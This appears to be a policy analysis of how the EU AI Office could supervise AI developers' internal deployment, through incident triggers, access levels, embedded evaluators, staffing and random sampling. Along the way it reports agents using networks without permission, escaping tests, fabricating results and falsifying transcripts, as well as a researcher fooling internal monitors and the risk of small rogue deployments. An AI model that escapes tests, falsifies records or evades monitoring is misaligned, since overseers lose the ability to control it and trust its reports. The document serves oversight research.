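An entry in the register says little about how dangerous a model is in practice. For that, the Office would need to know which teams use the model, how many agents run at once, whether they can reach the internet or change production code, and how much of their activity the company monitors. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* suggests three further subjects for outside assessment:

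- what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour
- whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them
- how much the automation of AI research is speeding up the growth of capabilities

American state laws require summaries on internal use every three months. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that its developer assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the assessment may describe a system that no longer exists. They propose triggers based on capabilities, uses and patterns of incidents, which a supervisor could turn into rules like these:

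| Event | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| A model gets internet access, write access to production code or permission to start training runs | Repeat the relevant tests and report before the change |
| A test shows a large gain in hacking, deception or autonomous work | Report within two weeks and reassess the safeguards |
| Staff start using the model for a new high-stakes task | Update the register and reassess the risk |
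| An agent uses a network or account without permission | Report within five days and review the monitoring |

The last rule would have applied to OpenAI in late May 2026, when a team noticed an agent using the internet without permission. The AI Office would have heard about it in early June, more than a month before the Hugging Face intrusion. The Office might still have misjudged the danger, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June, but it could have asked how the company isolated its tests.

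Kwon and Casper warn that event-based rules could be complex to administer, and that companies could train models to pass the evaluations that serve as triggers. They also suggest continuous logging, in which a company keeps auditable records of every modification, evaluation and incident. The supervisor would not read most of these records, but after an accident it could use them to work out what the company had changed and when.

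### Incident channels and the whistleblower tool

The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents but not near misses. Near misses are more common, and reports of them could alert a supervisor to a problem before it causes damage. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already recorded 44 cases in which large developers' agents defied their users, escaped from tests or fabricated results. The AI Office could open a separate channel for near misses, accept short reports through it and promise not to fine a company for what it discloses there. It could then look for faults that recur across companies, which no single developer can see.

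When a company does not report, its employees are the main alternative source of information. The Commission opened a whistleblower tool for the AI Act in November 2025. It accepts reports in any official EU language, and senders can stay anonymous while answering the Office's questions through an encrypted mailbox. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the Act, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that the directive covers it. An engineer who meets this test should not lose protection just because a court later decides that the Act did not apply to an internal model.

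An engineer in California has less protection. The directive works through member states' laws, which are unlikely to protect someone employed in San Francisco, and SB 53 protects warnings to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, not to EU authorities. Employees also have reason to be cautious. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

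### Levels of access

Before an evaluation, the Office would have to decide how much access it needs. More access would let it check more claims, but would also expose more of the developer's secrets.

| Access | What a supervisor could verify | What would stay hidden | Security needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries through an interface | What the model can do in tests | What it has done inside the company | Protected accounts and test questions |
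| Model internals, including written reasoning | Whether the model conceals knowledge or recognises a test | How staff use it | Work on the developer's premises or in an equally secure facility |
| Logs of internal use | Which permissions agents had, what they did and which alerts followed | Whatever nobody recorded | Reading on site, with protection for code and personal data |
| Interviews | Why staff acted on a warning or ignored it | What staff do not know or are afraid to say | Private conversations and protection from retaliation |
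| Presence on site | Whether the company follows its own procedures | Teams and systems outside the agreed scope | Vetted staff and limits on later employment |

Most outside testing has used the first level, often on a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, because the problem arose much earlier in development. They also reveal little about a company's procedures, and many risks depend on those as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it now works as an embedded evaluator, but the July timeline supports it. On-call staff had let a test continue after an alert, which outside testers could not have learned by querying GPT-5.6 Sol.

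Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone who helps it apply the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, store the data securely and delete it when they no longer need it. The necessity rule is a reason to read logs in the developer's office rather than copy them to Brussels. The Commission may also exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if it has a suitable confidentiality arrangement with them. These regulators could one day include New York's new office.

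The duty to delete is awkward for models that change continuously, because the Office may need last year's logs to judge this year's model. The developer could keep the logs and send the Office a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The Office could then check that a log it receives in December is the same one that existed in June. A hash does not prove that the log was accurate when it was hashed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident. A supervisor would therefore want a second record that the agents cannot write to, such as a log of network traffic.

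### Trials of outside access in 2026

In the first trial, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very robust. It expected agents to be able to make such deployments substantially more robust in the following months.

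METR assessed companies, not individual models, and did not tie the assessment to any release, which makes it a useful template for supervising internal deployment. METR ran a second assessment between August and October. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the evidence behind the first, which included benchmarks, incidents that companies had reported privately, and a researcher's test of Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company. The researcher could disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitoring the researcher's own notes would have revealed the attempt almost at once, so METR thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

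METR accepted weaker terms than a public authority should. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and could redact non-public information about itself. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR admits that its wish for good relations influenced how hard it resisted redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

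The review of the Hugging Face incident examined a single case in more depth. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, read about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI agents, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. The review covered 26 June to 13 July, a longer period than Fortune reported, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own investigation process, the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on its internal network.

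OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, and on the last visit the company provided 1,196, some of which they already had. METR praises OpenAI for its openness, but the first selection was less than a quarter of what turned out to be relevant, and the investigators got the rest only because the company agreed. A supervisor should therefore be able to define the search itself.

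In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team has six people, who have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

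Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

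OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can get source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on the assessment. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

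Apollo's pilot with OpenAI is the closest to this subject. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months examining, among other things, whether models try to subvert their developers' controls during internal deployment. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates.

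According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, only two of the four assessors in OpenAI's pilot seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised. The reported terms support that criticism. Access to internal messages is particularly important for supervising internal deployment, because staff are likely to discuss a strange result with each other before anyone files a report.

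### Staff and budget

The AI Office employs more than 125 people, according to the European Commission. That number covers all six units, including those that promote AI, and it includes lawyers, economists and administrative assistants as well as technology specialists. The Office recruits through an expression-of-interest form and also buys expertise. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for six contracts, worth a total of about €9 million, for technical assistance on AI safety, including work on cyberattacks and loss of control. By comparison, METR's *Updates* records that METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

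The UK AI Security Institute's strengths and weaknesses are almost the reverse of the AI Office's. It is a government body whose technical staff test models and publish research, but no statute lets it demand access, so it depends on agreements with developers. Even so, it tested Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026, while the Commission was still negotiating. Developers evidently value testers who can tell them something useful about their models. But the Institute could not compel a developer that refused access, which is when legal powers matter most.

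The estimate below of how many people the AI Office would need to supervise internal deployment at eight developers for a year is only illustrative. It assumes that each person works 200 days and that the developers cooperate, and it takes some of its numbers from the trials. The monitoring test is based on an exercise at OpenAI in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee worked for three weeks, and the extended assessment copies Apollo's pilot.

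| Work for one developer | Assumption | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Register, reports and follow-up questions | One full-time technical and one half-time legal officer | 300 |
| Tests of internal monitoring | Two people for three weeks, twice | 60 |
| New assessments after triggering events | Four people for ten days, four times | 160 |
| Investigation of a serious incident | Three people for 30 days, once | 90 |
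| Extended assessment on site | Six people for four months | 400 |
| Total | | 1,010 |

Supervising eight developers would take 8,080 person-days, or about 40 people, about 36 of them technical specialists. Another 12 could run the secure computing, build tests and manage the work. The total of 52 is about 42% of the Office's current staff. As a rough check based on METR's team at Anthropic, a permanent team of six at each of the eight developers would come to 48 people.

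The total is sensitive to two assumptions. Without the extended assessments, it falls to about 36 people. With four serious incidents per developer instead of one, it rises to about 63. The higher incident count is plausible. According to ITPro, California's attorney general claims in a lawsuit that 80 incidents at OpenAI showed a loss of control. Spending ten days on each would take one person four years.

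If each employee cost €150,000 a year including overheads, 52 people would cost €7.8 million. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for the Hugging Face review, so eight similar investigations would add about $3.2 million. These sums are small for the Union and even smaller for the industry. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Cost is therefore a weak objection to supervision. Recruitment is a more serious one, because the Office would compete with developers and evaluators for three dozen specialists, and developers can pay them far more.

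### Capture, leaks and false assurance

The companies choose their own evaluators and can decline to invite them back, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on the company they assess or hold equity in it. Yet *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, notes that Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation directly and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. METR accepts no payment but accepts free computing from developers, and its own account of the *Frontier Risk Report* shows that unpaid evaluators can also be reluctant to offend.

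A public authority with its own budget and a legal right to information would depend less on developers' goodwill, but it would still depend on it to some extent. Its staff may hope to work for a developer later, and it may rely on outside experts who need the companies' cooperation. The Office could reduce these conflicts of interest by rotating staff among the developers they supervise, requiring a waiting period before staff join a developer, and assigning contractors only to companies with which they have no current agreement. The last rule would be hard to follow because there are so few experienced evaluators.

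Developers have some reason to fear leaks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A supervisor with access to eight developers would be a more attractive target than any evaluator. It would also know the trade secrets of all eight, whereas the companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at even two of them at once. The best protection is to leave the most valuable material on the developer's premises. Supervision can still be thorough under this arrangement, since Anthropic has given METR broad access without revealing its models' architecture.

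Outside assessment could also make a company look safer than it is. METR and Redwood had to rely for much of their reading on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR says that these agents made errors, sometimes adopted the perspective of the agents they were studying, and could have misled the investigators without anyone noticing. A supervisor could use another developer's model, but that would send one company's secrets to its competitor. An open-weight model on the Office's own computers would avoid both problems, though its analysis would be somewhat weaker.

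Apollo negotiated the right to explain the conditions of its work in public, and it would also help if the AI Office stated after each assessment what it had asked for and not received. The Office could also check a developer's claims by random sampling. Suppose a developer says that it monitors all its internal agents but misses 5% of their runs. A random sample of 59 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one unmonitored run. If the developer missed only 1%, the Office would need a sample of 299 for the same chance. It would have to draw the sample from a complete list, such as the computing cluster's usage records, because these probabilities would not hold for runs the developer selected.
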